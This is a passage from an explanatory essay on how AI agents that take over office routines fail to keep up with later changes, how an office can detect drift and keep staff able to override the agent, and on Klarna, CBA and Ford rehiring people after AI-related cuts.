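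One was the inspection of rooms for damage at the end of the year. Staff often did it after the students had left, and parents paid the bills, often through the father's secretary. The building directors thought the parents paid too easily, because the students never had to answer for what they had broken. One director began listing each room's condition with its residents at the start of the year and going over the list with them before they left. By the end of the study every director did this.

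An agent trained on the first year's records would have learned to inspect empty rooms and send bills. It would have looked successful if judged by the money it recovered. The directors changed the routine because they thought housing should teach students responsibility, and the payment records contained no sign that anything was wrong.

The routine for moving 10,000 students into a dozen halls also kept changing. To end traffic jams, an administrator arranged one-way streets with the city police and gave each car 30 minutes to unload. The new arrangement drew attention to carpet sellers who were blocking the entrances, so staff found them another place. Then the athletics department scheduled a home football game for the day when students usually began to arrive. An agent working from past records would have had no reason to ask the athletics department about its plans.

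Feldman found that people in both routines were mostly responding to earlier results. The study covered one organization, whose staff had a good deal of freedom, so it can't show how fast an accounts office changes. But it suggests another drawback of handing over the work. An agent fixed to last year's records misses later adjustments, and if people no longer see the results, the office may stop making adjustments.

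### Noticing drift and staying able to fix it

Suppose in March the company agrees to let suppliers add a fuel surcharge. The agent keeps holding these invoices or passing them to the clerk, who has to release them. If the clerk normally overrides three of the agent's decisions a month, chance alone would produce eight or more overrides in only about 1 percent of months, so eight is a good reason to look for a cause.

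| Sign of drift | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| More overrides | The number also falls when the clerk stops checking |
| More complaints | Suppliers complain about late money, seldom about too much |
| More rework, such as refunds and corrected payments | It may arrive weeks after the error |

The office can get a steadier measure by having the clerk handle some invoices from start to finish without seeing the agent's draft. Twelve mismatches and 50 matching invoices a month would include about four that should be held. At 15 minutes per mismatch and two per match, they would take the clerk less than five hours. Doing this gives the clerk practice, shows where the clerk and the agent now disagree, and adds new decisions to the records. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift.

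Planting fake errors to keep the clerk alert is less attractive. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it.

When the clerk overrides the agent, the reason should include what the clerk knew and where it came from, such as "Fuel surcharge, agreed by purchasing in March". A reason like "Incorrect hold" would not help whoever has to fix the agent. Somebody should review the reasons each month and add any lasting changes to the SOP.

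The office also needs people who can run the routine without the agent. A new clerk should do the whole job for a few months before supervising, and the office can switch the agent off for a day every quarter to find out which steps nobody remembers how to do. When NNSA restarted production of Fogbank, the warhead material, it had almost nobody left with experience doing the work.

Keeping this ability costs money, and a company needn't keep all of it. The part to protect is knowledge of its suppliers and buyers, because the company can hire another bookkeeper within weeks, but a new hire won't already know them.

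### Companies that brought people back

Press reports now call it an "AI boomerang" when a company cuts jobs because of AI and then fills them again. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some surveys, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. A company can regret the decision without rehiring anyone, so the combined figure doesn't give a rate of reversals. An Associated Press report, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026), says the true rate is hard to know, partly because companies don't always announce reversals.

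Experts quoted there blame work that nobody had written down. Betsy Summers of the research firm Forrester says that companies overlook what employees do beyond their job descriptions, and Brooks Holtom of Georgetown University says they spend too little time understanding how the work gets done. Their view agrees with the research on copying routines, but it is an opinion about companies in general, and the best-known cases support it to varying degrees.

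Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025 after relying heavily on a chatbot. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs. This doesn't establish whether the chatbot lacked knowledge that the staff had, or whether customers simply wanted to talk to a person.

At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the cause looks more like a bad forecast. The bank introduced a voice bot in June 2025. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* reports that the bot asked callers what they needed and sent them to a suitable specialist. In July the bank declared 45 customer service jobs redundant. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and having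 team leaders answer the phone. Both claims could be true if the bot handled some calls but the number customers made grew by more.

In August the bank withdrew the cuts. It told Information Age that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had never been redundant. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The bank let the 45 workers keep their jobs, move to other roles, or take the payment and leave. Losing their knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the bank reversed the decision within weeks and could still offer them their current roles.

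Ford comes closest to a case of lost tacit knowledge. Charles Poon, its head of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that introducing AI and adjusting its design requirements would produce a high-quality product. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* reports that some of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use what they knew in its automated systems. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* adds that this made the systems less able to find faults early in development.

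Despite the headlines, none of these reports shows that Ford dismissed the engineers to replace them with AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, says Ford hired the 350 over three years and that they include former employees and people from its suppliers. Bussewitz writes that Ford "hired or promoted" them. The engineers train younger staff, reprogram AI tools and hold compulsory weekly design reviews. Ford is also using more AI, including a system of over 1,000 cameras that checks parts in 33 plants.

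Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality between 2025 and 2026. The company credits its veteran engineers, its AI tools and a change of culture, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects. A list of the faults the veterans caught after the AI tools had passed the design would be much better evidence.
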